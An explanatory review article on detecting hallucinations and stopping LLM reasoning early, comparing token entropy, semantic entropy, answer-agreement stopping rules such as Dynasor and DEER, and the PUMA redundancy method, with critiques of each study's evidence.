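Refusals are a different problem because a refusal can be the right answer. A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, just as it does a well-known fact. Mason and Anand conclude that entropy becomes less useful for detecting dishonesty as models become more honest. That is true for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which is what their AUROC measures, but when the goal is to find fabrications, low entropy on an honest refusal is desirable. Low entropy is harmful when a model refuses a question it could have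 answered, because it makes an unhelpful reply look reliable. How a test treats refusals therefore affects how good entropy looks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, excludes refusals.

Mason and Anand make a fairly strong practical case for entropy. Without any checking, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. A perfect checker that replaced the bad answers in a random 30% should raise that to about 83%. Choosing the longest answers for checking raised it to 87.6%, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

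Mason and Anand's theoretical case is weaker. They argue that ordinary training can't change a model's entropy without also changing how often it is right, so entropy is harder to fake than wording. But instruction tuning halved the entropy of OpenCoder's failing programs without making entropy a better guide to failure, which is a counterexample to any tight link between entropy and accuracy. Mason and Anand also accept that a model can produce nonsense with low entropy.

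### When the right answer loses at the deciding token

A model sometimes answers wrongly even though it gave the right answer a good deal of probability. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the token at which a model commits to an answer, which is the first token for instruction-tuned models answering short factual questions. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. If the total was at least 0.2 and the model still answered wrongly, they called it a commitment failure.

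In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several names. The accepted openings had a total probability of about 0.50, but it was split among tokens such as "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.312, so greedy decoding chose it and began a wrong answer.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, commitment failures made up 16 to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. The largest Llama model had more of them than the smallest (780 versus 401), although it gave fewer wrong answers overall (1,659 versus 2,559).

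Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often answer wrongly despite knowing the answer, but most of the cases they count are weak evidence of this. In about 80% of them, the model's first token matched the right answer and the error came later. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert", the first-token probability of "Adam" includes every Adam the model might have named. Strict marking may also inflate this group, since a right answer in an unlisted form could start with the right token and still be marked wrong. The clearer cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up only about 3 to 10% of all wrong answers.

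Those clearer cases can't have very low entropy at the first token. If the right answer has at least 0.2 of the probability, no wrong token can have more than 0.8, and the lowest possible entropy is 0.72 bits. Measuring entropy at that token would reveal some doubt, but averaging it over a long answer could hide that.

Low entropy is more misleading when the right and wrong answers begin with the same words. For example, a model may write "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington. In such cases, Yeom and colleagues found that entropy at the second token was close to zero in the largest instruction-tuned models, and they take this to mean that the model had already committed to the wrong phrase. But "Washington" appears in both answers, just as "William" appears in both William Faulkner and William Golding, so one would have to measure entropy at the token where the answers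 first differ.

The deciding token is hard to find in a longer answer. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the deciding token had the highest entropy in only 20% of them. Entropy peaked at the deciding token in both right and wrong answers, and the values for the two overlapped widely.

In small models and models without instruction tuning, these errors come largely from treating each token as a separate candidate. In large instruction-tuned models, they come more from the training. The average probability of a wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in models of similar sizes without instruction tuning. Yeom and colleagues propose grouping the most probable tokens by the answer they begin and choosing the group with the highest total probability.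 This could correct the Saint Basil's example, but not cases where a single wrong token is more probable than all forms of the right answer combined.

### Is entropy useless in small models?

Mudgal claims that token entropy is "blind" in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mudgal attributes this to small models skipping the reasoning and replying with a single letter or word, to which they give a probability above 0.999.

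The evidence for this is shaky. The 35 combinations involve only four small models, with 20 to 50 questions each. The near-zero entropies also conflict with how much the answers varied in Mudgal's own samples. The marking looks unreliable too. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, the Llama model scored 0%, although guessing would give about 50%. Many answers were probably marked wrong because the marking program could not read them.

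Other results suggest that entropy can work at this scale. Mean entropy did clearly better than guessing for the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that Zhu and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Averaged over eight question-answering datasets, its AUROC was 0.712 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.672 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size alone does not determine whether the signal works.

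The type of task also matters. For the same small Llama model, perplexity was little better than guessing on code (0.543) and scientific reasoning (0.513), while for an 8-billion-parameter Llama it scored 0.638 and 0.645. If Mudgal's readings are right, much of the problem comes from the question format, because a one-letter answer provides only one place to measure uncertainty.

### What semantic entropy repairs

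Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than in wording. To compute it, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the Shannon entropy of the proportions of answers in each group. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and in a 2024 *Nature* paper Farquhar and colleagues presented it as a way to detect hallucinations.

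Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It answers "Canberra" four times, "The capital is Canberra" twice, and "It's Canberra", "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "Melbourne" once each. If we treat every wording as a different answer, the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and four of 0.1, and the entropy is 2.32 bits. Grouping by meaning leaves seven answers for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. Canberra contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 bits, Sydney 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.46, and Melbourne 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.33. The semantic entropy is therefore about 1.16 bits, so half of the original entropy came from wording. If the model had named Canberra all ten times, each time in different words, grouping would have reduced the entropy from 3.32 bits to zero.

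This repair doesn't always produce a better detector. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question and found that semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on question answering for all four of their main models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.625 and perplexity had 0.760. On school mathematics problems, semantic entropy scored 0.509 for that model, about the same as guessing, while perplexity scored 0.783. Grouping the answers by meaning is one likely difficulty, since it is much harder to tell whether two worked solutions mean the same thing than whether two short answers name the same city.

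### The same wrong answer every time

If all ten answers had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would also have been zero. Sampling reveals only disagreement between a model's answers, so it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A model whose answers vary slightly can also look certain by chance. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all ten samples will give that answer.

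Mudgal found that Gemma3-1B had near-zero semantic entropy on all five datasets, although it got only 40 to 65% of the questions right. These consistent mistakes did not cause Mudgal's system to pass questions to the larger model. Accuracy stayed the same on three datasets and fell on the other two.

These errors come from what the model learned, so regrouping its answers can't correct them. As Yeom and colleagues point out, the 2024 paper separates confidently wrong answers from the errors semantic entropy targets, which are confabulations, or false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It's fair to say the method was never meant to catch consistent mistakes, but someone who sees only a low score can't tell such a mistake from a correct answer.

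A model can also become consistent in a mistake once it has written it down. In a long answer, each new sentence depends on the earlier ones, so one false claim can lead to others, an effect known as snowballing. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether semantic entropy can detect these later false claims. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first fabrication in an answer with that of fabrications that directly followed another.

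The follow-on fabrications had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy than the other fabrications in every model. For the largest model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Follow-on fabrications were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). Their lower entropy weakens the signal but doesn't remove it, and the comparison covers only false claims. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, the score might still rank true and false claims as well as it does earlier in the answer.

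Chakrabarti also gives a mathematical argument. Let p be the probability that the model gives a token, let r be the probability that a stronger reference model gives it, and let δ = log p − log r. Averaging over the model's own distribution,

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The first term reflects how far apart the two models are on average, and the second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, reflects how unevenly they differ across the possible tokens. Since risk depends on r, nobody can compute it from the model's own probabilities. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors using only those probabilities cannot detect it, but this does not follow from the algebra. Nobody can compute correctness from those probabilities either, but entropy still predicts it to some extent.

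Entropy, the average difference and the risk all rose at the start of the first fabrication. The rise in entropy halved within one token, while the rises in the other two took about three to five tokens to halve. In the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy went from 0.57 nats before the fabrication to 1.39 at its start, then settled at 0.63. Once the false claim is part of the text, the model can continue it fluently, so the fault lies partly in the text it is working from.

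Using the entropy spike at the start to catch the first fabrication might prevent the ones that follow. In answers from the 8-billion-parameter model that mixed true and false claims, 50% of claims after an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% after a supported one. Even if snowballing caused the whole difference, catching the first error would still leave many later ones, because the model also makes unsupported claims after supported ones.

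### Trying again when the model is uncertain

Rakasi and colleagues had three code models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters write another program when the first seemed likely to have high entropy. To avoid sampling many programs for every task, they trained a classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether semantic entropy was high. If the classifier's score was above a threshold, the model wrote a new program, for up to five attempts. If no attempt scored below the threshold, the system kept the one with the lowest score.

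Accuracy fell in five of six combinations of model and benchmark, but by no more than six problems in each. On the HumanEval test, which had only 31 problems, the three models solved three, one and one fewer. On 155 BigCodeBench tasks, two models solved five and six fewer, while the third solved nine more. These results are fairly good evidence that retrying did not reliably help, but weak evidence that it does harm. Using entropy thresholds to change the decoding method at uncertain tokens also lowered accuracy in four of six combinations.

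Part of the failure comes from the method. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary, so it is the same for every answer to that question. A classifier that predicted it perfectly would give every attempt the same score, and the system would have no basis for choosing between them. Retrying also replaces the model's most probable program with a random sample, which is often worse. A wrong program with a low score never triggers a retry.

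Rakasi and colleagues also let the models retry until a program passed its tests, which raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 6 to 26 percentage points. But this comparison favours the tests. A program that passes is never replaced, and the tests that end the retries also appear to determine the final score, so accuracy could hardly fall.

They suggest using uncertainty to decide which programs to test, not to replace testing. This could save time when tests are slow, if most programs with low uncertainty are correct. With CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, a developer who skipped tests for the quarter of programs with the lowest uncertainty would have accepted 285 programs, all of them wrong.

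## If the answer stops changing, has the model finished reasoning?

A reasoning model can assign a probability near 1 to one answer halfway through its trace and to a different answer at the end. Entropy and trial-answer confidence each describe a single point in the trace, so neither shows directly whether an answer will last. Engineers who use answer persistence instead take trial answers at several points as the trace grows and end it once the answers stop changing.

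### Stopping when the last few answers agree

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, developed a stopping rule of this kind. Certaindex is their measure of certainty, and Dynasor is the software that uses it to manage a model's workload. Later papers use both names for the stopping rule.

At a fixed interval, such as every 64 tokens, the program appends the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem. Final Answer:" to the trace and records the model's reply. It then removes both, and the model continues the original trace. After each reading, the program takes the last w answers and computes

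C = (number of those answers that equal the newest one) / w

The program ends the trace when C reaches a threshold. Suppose w is 4 and the threshold is 1. After the answers 12, 15, 15 and 15, C is 0.75 and the model continues. If the next answer is also 15, C is 1 and the program ends the trace with 15 as the final answer. Answers containing words such as "wait" or "hmm" don't count, because these words suggest the model is still unsure.

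On AMC23, a reasoning model wrote a median of 2,700 tokens per problem but could typically give the right answer after 830. Finding that point requires the answer key, as with the similar figures in *Settle*. The rule itself used 11 to 29% fewer tokens with the same accuracy across three sets of math problems and three sizes of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The 11 to 29% saving is relative to giving every problem the same token limit, with the limit set to reach the same accuracy. This is a weaker result than shortening full traces by that much without losing accuracy. It also doesn't come from one setting fixed in advance. Fu and colleagues tried reading intervals from 32 to 320 tokens and varied how many answers had to agree, which gave them a curve of accuracy against tokens. They compared this curve with the one for uniform limits at accuracy levels they chose for each model size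 and dataset.

### The argument from convergence

Fu and colleagues accept that a stable answer can be wrong. They claim that further reasoning is unlikely to change it, and they offer a proof.

Let P₁, P₂, … be the model's probability distributions over trial answers after each step of the trace. With enough readings, the observed share of each answer approximates the average of these distributions over a window of k steps. Moving the window forward one step drops the oldest distribution and adds a new one, so if the average stays the same, those two distributions must be equal. If the average stays the same for windows of both k and k − 1 steps, repeating this argument shows that all the distributions in a stretch of about 2k steps are equal.

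This shows only that the distribution has been constant so far. The proof assumes that once the distribution has been constant for long enough, it stays the same through the end of the trace. But a stopping rule has to determine whether a stable answer is final, and the proof can't settle that because it assumes it.

The proof also requires far more readings than the rule uses. In the bound that Fu and colleagues derive, the probability of a misleading estimate is at most

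2^(M+2) × k × e^(−(k−1)ε²/2)

where M is the number of different answers and ε is the error one is willing to accept in the estimated shares. With two possible answers, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, k has to be about 2,700. At one reading every 64 tokens, that is roughly 175,000 tokens, while the traces in their experiments had a limit of 16,000. Worst-case bounds like this are often much too pessimistic, but this one lends no support to stopping after three matching answers.

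### Ten sentences with the same answer

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker after every sentence and let the model answer by greedy decoding. Before testing a stopping rule, they measured in hindsight what fraction of a trace was complete when the answer changed for the last time. If the last change came at the seventh of ten sentences, this fraction was 0.7. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the most common fractions were near 0 on NaturalQuestions (short factual questions), around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME.

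In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) report that five reasoning models generated 41 to 52% of their tokens after the trial answer first matched the final one. This figure is more hopeful, but it overstates how many tokens a safe stop could save, because it counts from the first match even if the model then drops the answer and returns to it later.

Liu and Wang tested a rule that ends a trace when ten sentences in a row give the same answer. On NaturalQuestions, it saved 21 to 45% of the tokens, and accuracy rose slightly for all five models. More reasoning can do harm when a question depends on recall. In one full trace, a model asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King* gave the correct answer, Moira Kelly, then rejected it and moved on to Julie Kavner.

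The same rule failed badly on harder problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 67% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 91% to 55% for the 32-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 AIME, the five models scored between 40% and 77% with full traces, but between 13% and 20% with the rule. The abstract's claim that the paper's methods save tokens "with little or no accuracy drop" therefore does not hold for this rule on difficult mathematics.

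The convergence ratios help explain the failure. On MATH-500, the larger model's answer most often settled about four fifths of the way through the trace, so stopping only after that point would typically save a fifth of the trace or less. The rule saved 75%, so it must often have stopped before the answer settled. Ten short sentences can easily pass within a single step of a long solution.

Liu and Wang had more success with a small neural network that reads the model's hidden states after each sentence. They trained it to recognise when the trial answer had reached its final value. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with 23 to 39 for the ten-sentence rule. It also saved much less, at 10 to 32%. So it is possible to predict to some extent that an answer won't change again, but recent agreement is a poor way to do it.

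### Testing rules on frozen traces

Mo and colleagues studied answer persistence in the most detail. They generated one full trace per problem, then took every trial answer from a copy of the trace's opening part. This kept the trial answers from influencing the reasoning and let them score every stopping rule on the same traces. They also included the tokens in the trial answers in each rule's token count.

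This study is the source of the MATH-500 problem on which the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model first answered 37 and later, correctly, 46. The readings were 64 tokens apart, so the ten identical answers spanned 576 tokens. A rule that requires three matching answers stops at token 256 and returns 37. Requiring eight matching answers still returns 37.

This was common. On 1,500 traces from the same model, a rule requiring three matching answers without hedging words fired 1,477 times. The answer was correct in 50.5% of those cases, whereas the finished traces were correct in 90.7%. In 736 of the 1,500 traces, the model at some point gave three matching answers that differed from its final one, and 84% of those traces still ended with the correct answer.

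Across two models and three benchmarks, half of the traces had their first three matching answers within the first tenth of their length. These early answers were correct only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model finished its reasoning. Among the few traces whose answers first matched between 40 and 60% of the way through, the matching answer was correct 77% of the time.

Mo and colleagues say that agreement among trial answers tracks correctness once a trace has finished, but their evidence is weak. When the last five trial answers matched, 90.4% of the traces were correct, which is no better than the 90.7% for all finished traces. Of the 186 traces in which every trial answer matched, 97.8% were correct, but these probably came from the easiest problems.

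### Why an unfinished answer can repeat

A model gives a trial answer whenever it is asked for one, so Mo and colleagues argue that early trial answers are often placeholders that the model gives because it was asked, without support from its reasoning. They offer three kinds of evidence.

First, they asked for the answer in two different ways at the same points of the same traces. If the model had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, the wording should matter little. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16% of the time in the final third. Over all 46,360 pairs, their accuracy differed by less than one point, so the disagreement was not simply due to one wording being worse.

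This is good evidence that early answers are unsettled, but it doesn't quite show that repeated early answers are. The 54% covers all early readings, including those where the answer was already changing from one reading to the next. It would be more useful to know how often the second wording gives a different answer in the middle of a run of identical ones. If it often does, requiring both wordings to agree might be a better rule, which Mo and colleagues suggest but did not test.

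Second, two people labelled all 134 cases from an exploratory run in which the trial answers agreed but were wrong. The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 24.6% of these cases. In 56.7%, it had not reached a conclusion, and the trial answer was a guess, a placeholder or an intermediate result. The other 18.7% were formatting artifacts. These shares probably don't apply to stricter rules, because the run used a short window and a limit of 3,072 tokens, and unfinished answers are most common when a rule stops the model early.

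In two traces, the model repeated a placeholder answer long before it reached the correct one. One problem asked for a cosine whose correct value is −24/25. The model gave 0 as its first trial answer and repeated it for 27 readings, until token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. It later reached −24/25 and kept it to the end. Even a rule requiring 24 matching answers would have returned 0. Another problem asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. From token 384 to token 1,600, every trial answer was the letter D, although the question was not multiple choice. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last reading.

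Third, they counted how often stopping early changed the answer. They varied W, the number of matching answers a rule requires, and took readings every 128 tokens. At W = 12, the rule saved 32% of the tokens and stopped 2,045 traces that would have finished within the token limit. In 216 of these, the rule returned a different answer from the trace's final one. In 155 of those cases, the model would have gone on to correct a wrong answer. In 45, both answers were wrong. In the remaining 16, the rule returned a right answer that the model would later have abandoned.

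Mo and colleagues point out that some imbalance is inevitable, because a model that is right 93% of the time has far more right answers to lose than to gain. The count also leaves out traces that reached the token limit. If those count as wrong, the number of rescued answers rises from 16 to 57. The rule then loses a net 98 correct answers over all 3,420 traces, or 2.9 percentage points, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than the ratio of 155 to 16 suggests.

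Raising W, the number of matching answers required before stopping, helps up to a point. When a rule required only one answer, 60% of its stops returned a non-final answer. That share fell to 10.6% with 12 matching answers and 7.0% with 24. With 30 it was still 7.2%, and the rule saved only 8% of the tokens. Mo and colleagues conclude that demanding more agreement can't screen out unfinished answers. But the share may have levelled off because a rule that needs 30 readings 128 tokens apart can't stop a trace before token 3,840. It therefore acts only on long traces, which tend to come from harder problems, and the risk on any given problem might still be falling as W rises.

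### Readings of one trace are not separate votes

Agreement is much better evidence when the answers come from separate runs than when they come from a single trace. Suppose a model misreads a question in three of every ten runs and then always gives the same wrong answer. The probability that three separate runs all give that answer is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. A single trace has a 0.3 probability of opening with the misreading, and if it does, its next three trial answers will probably all repeat the error. The probability of three matching wrong answers from one trace is therefore close to 0.3, so the second and third answers add almost no evidence.

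Successive readings of one trace are based on nearly the same text. If one reading is taken at token 2,000 and the next at token 2,064, the first 2,000 tokens make up 97% of the text behind the second. Taking readings more often therefore produces more matching answers, but not more evidence that the model has finished reasoning.

Separate runs aren't fully independent either, since they share the model's training, so all ten can wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of independence between readings from one trace doesn't by itself prove that agreement is a bad stopping signal. Early exit tries to predict how this particular trace will end, so it makes sense to read this trace. But a trial answer reflects the reasoning so far and reveals little about the steps still to come. Mo and colleagues did not run an experiment that varied how closely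 the readings depend on each other, so this part of their explanation is untested.

Certaindex also refers to a measure of agreement among separately sampled answers. For this measure, Fu and colleagues rescale semantic entropy so that 1 means all the answers agree and 0 means every answer is different. The failures described here concern only repeated readings of one trace.

### 3,520 rules, none of them acceptable

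Each of these rules may have been badly tuned, so Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 of them. The rules required 60, 80 or 100% of the last 1 to 30 answers to agree, with readings taken every 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, or at events such as a drop in entropy. Some also set a minimum trace length, ignored answers that were only a letter, or excluded answers with hedging words.

Before the evaluation, they fixed three standards. The strictest allowed a loss of 1 percentage point and required a net saving of at least 10%. The second allowed 2 points and required 20%, and the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. To meet a standard, a rule also had to save tokens in at least 80% of the 18 test settings, or 70% for the loosest standard. Each setting was one model on one benchmark with one random seed.

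No rule met any of the three standards on the problems set aside for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules kept the loss to 1 point or less, and the best of these saved 0.2% of the tokens. Saving 10% meant a loss of at least 2.7 points, saving 20% a loss of 6.2, and saving 30% a loss of 11.8. Leaving out the tokens used for the trial answers did not change the outcome.

The failure is convincing, but its size depends on how Mo and colleagues averaged the results. They gave every setting equal weight, although MATH-500 contributed 100 problems to each of its settings and AIME only 6. One more wrong answer on AIME in a single setting lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, nearly the whole 1-point drop allowed under the strictest standard. When they gave every problem equal weight instead, 634 rules stayed within that limit, and the best of them saved 9.1% but still narrowly failed.

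The results also varied a lot between sets of problems. Of the 478 rules that met the strictest standard on the training problems, 364 met it again on the final test problems, but none met it on the set used for choosing a rule. The median loss of the 478 rules was 4.5 points on that set and 0.6 on the test problems. Someone who had looked only at the test problems could have reported hundreds of working rules. So nobody could have used these data to pick one rule and relied on it across models and benchmarks, though the study doesn't show that stopping on agreement always does harm.

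The search also used only one wording for the trial answer, and all the problems were competition mathematics with answers that a program can check. Mo and colleagues repeated the search on two more models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and found nearly the same trade-off. On the Qwen model, a few rules did meet the two looser standards, and Mo and colleagues attribute this to the model's answers settling somewhat earlier.

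### Reading confidence instead of agreement

If these traces contained no unnecessary reasoning, every stopping rule would fail. To check, Mo and colleagues ran the same test on DEER, which has the model try an answer at words such as "wait" and stops if confidence in that answer is high. DEER met all three standards. With a confidence threshold of 0.995, it lost 0.33 points and saved 28.2% of the tokens. It also met the standards on the final test problems and on both further models.

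They also tested DEER's signal at the agreement rules' reading points, and the agreement signal at DEER's reading points, because the two methods differ in both respects. They used the 659 problems whose traces contained at least one of DEER's reading points.

| What the rule reads | Where it reads | Largest saving with at most 1 point lost | Accuracy change at 10% saving | Accuracy change at 20% saving |
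|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Original reading points | 0.2% | −2.7 points | −6.2 points |
| Agreement | DEER's reading points | 3.9% | −3.8 points | −10.2 points |
| Confidence | Original reading points | 13.9% | +0.7 points | −3.1 points |
| Confidence | DEER's reading points | 28.3% | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |

Replacing agreement with confidence reduced the accuracy loss at both sets of points, while moving the agreement rules to DEER's points increased it. The choice of reading points still affects the saving. Of the 28.1-point gap between the best savings in the first and last rows, Mo and colleagues attribute 13.7 to reading confidence, 8.9 to the reading points and 5.5 to needing fewer trial answers, since DEER needs about 9 per problem instead of 62. Confidence at the original reading points met none of the standards, but it missed the strictest one only because it saved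 tokens in 14 of the 18 settings instead of the required 15.

DEER also needs a well-chosen threshold. At 0.95 it lost 5.9 points on the same problems and would have failed all three standards. Min and colleagues tested that threshold on the full traces of five models, measuring confidence after every reasoning step. Confidence was again the better signal, but the first answer to exceed the threshold was still wrong 44% of the time, averaged over models and benchmarks, compared with 64% for the first three matching answers. DEER's success may also not carry over from mathematics to other subjects. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, one Llama-based model used about four times as many tokens with DEER as in its full traces.

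### Why two tests of Dynasor disagree

Mo and colleagues also ran Dynasor's rule for single traces at its default setting, which requires three matching answers from readings 64 tokens apart. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 15.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 79.8% to 23.9% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The rule stopped almost every trace and saved 77 to 90% of the tokens.

Min and colleagues, who used Dynasor as a baseline for their own method, PUMA, report much milder effects on five benchmarks. With Dynasor, the same DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 45.9%, and it used 36.6% fewer tokens. A related 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.1 points and used 8.6% fewer tokens, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 2.0 points and used 3.0% fewer. Two other models lost 6 to 7 points and used slightly more tokens than they did without Dynasor.

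The choice of benchmarks can't explain the difference, because it also appears on MATH-500 alone. With the same DeepSeek model, Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.2%, while Mo and colleagues found that it fell to about 50% under their simple three-answer rule. The settings are a more likely cause. Min and colleagues used the official code where they could, but they don't report how many answers had to match or how far apart the readings were. Their other results suggest that they didn't stop at the first three matching answers. When they applied that criterion to the Qwen model's full traces, the answer at the first stop was wrong 58% of the time on average. A run that stopped there would score around 42%, but they report 79.7% for Dynasor.

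A stricter setting would explain both the higher accuracy and the smaller saving. Dynasor's code includes one that requires eight matching answers. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, raising the requirement from three matching answers to eight cut the average loss from 63.0 to 31.6 points and the saving from 83% to 54%. Longer gaps between readings or a filter that discards more answers for hedging would have a similar effect. If so, the two studies describe the same trade-off, one with a rule that stops very early and the other with a rule that rarely stops early enough to save much.

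The results for Answer Convergence are more consistent. When Min and colleagues reproduced the method, the five models saved 82 to 91% of their tokens but lost 23 to 59 points, in line with the losses Liu and Wang found on hard problems.

A cautious stopping rule uses extra tokens because the model has to keep generating trial answers. If each trial answer is 32 tokens long and the model generates one after every 64 tokens of reasoning, a trace that never stops early uses 50% more tokens than it would without the rule. Longer answers increase this overhead. On programming problems, Dynasor roughly tripled the number of tokens the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used, and accuracy still fell from 51.8% to 43.0%.

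## Does a model that restates its earlier steps have nothing left to work out?

A trial answer can stay the same while the model still has steps to take, so the reasoning itself may offer other signs of completion. A model that is still solving a problem usually writes something new, such as another equation or case. Once it has a result, it often checks the result, rewords it and checks it again. Chunk redundancy, where a chunk restates the content of earlier chunks, could therefore show that the model has moved from solving to re-checking.

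Stopping rules that look only at answers often interrupt a model before it corrects itself. Min and colleagues therefore built PUMA on the idea that a model has nothing left to work out once it only restates earlier steps. One answer-based rule stops a trace after three matching trial answers. In 54.8% of the cases where it would have stopped on a wrong answer, the trace went on to the right one. For a rule that stops at high confidence, the share was 42.4%. If the idea behind PUMA holds, those traces should still have been producing new content when the rules would have stopped them.

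### How much of a trace is re-checking

Five models wrote 41 to 52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer, which suggests plenty of repetition. But this count includes traces whose final answer was wrong. *Settle* counts only traces that reach a correct answer early and keep it, and these still made up 84 to 85% of MATH-500 traces from two models besides Qwen3-4B.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models write after first stating an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had another model mark every line that stated a possible answer. More than 90% of the passages between one stated answer and the next left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of these passages replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

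These rare corrections still matter, because a trace can contain many re-checks. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. When they let it continue to a third answer on questions that seemed likely to need correction, the loss shrank from 3.8 points to 2.9, and it still used 24.5% fewer tokens.

Removing only the passages that look redundant can also lower accuracy. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), accuracy fell from 98.95% with full traces to 93.70% after pruning. Simply cutting the traces to the same length lowered it to 73.60%, so accuracy depends heavily on which text is removed.

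### How PUMA measures repetition

PUMA splits the trace at blank lines and merges short paragraphs into chunks of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters. A small embedding model, which is separate from the reasoning model, turns the text of each chunk into a vector. If f(rₜ) is the vector for chunk t, its redundancy score is

sₜ = max cos(f(rⱼ), f(rₜ)), for j from t − k to t − 1

The score is the highest cosine similarity between the new chunk and any of the k chunks before it. If k is 3 and the similarities are 0.10, 0.41 and 0.22, the score is 0.41. PUMA flags the chunk if the score is above 0.35.

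By default k is 1, so PUMA compares each chunk only with the one before it. Looking further back made the results worse. With k = 1, accuracy averaged over two models was 1.3 points higher than with full traces, but it was 2.9 points lower than with full traces when PUMA compared each chunk with all earlier ones. Min and colleagues suggest that a chunk can resemble a much earlier one and still add something to the current line of work. However, the default setting can miss a model returning to an idea it tried ten chunks ago.

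The PUMA paper describes the score as a substitute for semantic entropy that takes little compute and is applied to the chunks of one trace instead of to separate answers. Sorting chunks by meaning throughout a trace would be slow, while PUMA's detector added only 0.4 to 1.1% to the running time.

### Why similar chunks can still make progress

General-purpose embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and nearly all the chunks in a trace are about the same problem. In the twelve-pen example, "the four packs cost $8" and "25% off $8 is $6" share a topic and a number, but the second statement solves the problem. "Adding $2 for each pack gives $8" only repeats the result of "four times two is eight", even though the two statements share few words.

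*Chopping Trees* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in its method, which merges similar reasoning steps and may combine steps that read alike but develop different ideas. This mistake is especially likely at the start of a solution. According to *Slim-SC* (2025), separate attempts at a problem often begin by restating it and defining variables, so they look alike even if they later take different approaches. Its method therefore waits a number of steps, such as 20, before comparing them.

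Min and colleagues instead retrained the embedding model to recognise lack of progress. GPT-5-mini labelled pairs of chunks as new or redundant, and a second model rewrote new chunks into versions that sounded natural but added nothing. Training on about 700,000 examples then moved the embeddings of redundant pairs closer together and those of new steps further away. On held-out examples, the retrained model gave the redundant chunk a higher similarity than the new one 91% of the time. Redundant pairs had an average similarity of 0.333, slightly below the threshold of 0.35, so PUMA misses some restatements, which mainly reduces the saving.

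Without retraining, the same embedding model lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at a threshold of 0.42 and by 3.7 points at 0.50, averaged over two models. Min and colleagues conclude that retraining is essential, but a much higher threshold might have worked better. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the version without retraining saved about 46% of the tokens, the same as PUMA saved with no redundancy test, so it was probably flagging almost every chunk as redundant.

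### Three checks and a fallback

A flagged chunk does not end the trace. PUMA takes a trial answer there and another at the next flagged chunk, then stops if three conditions hold:

- The confidence in the first trial answer is above 0.98.
- The second trial answer is the same as the first.
- The confidence in the second is no more than 0.03 lower.

Suppose a model has to work out how many minutes a bus trip takes. The bus travels 150 km at 60 km/h and stops for 20 minutes on the way. The trace and all the numbers below are invented.

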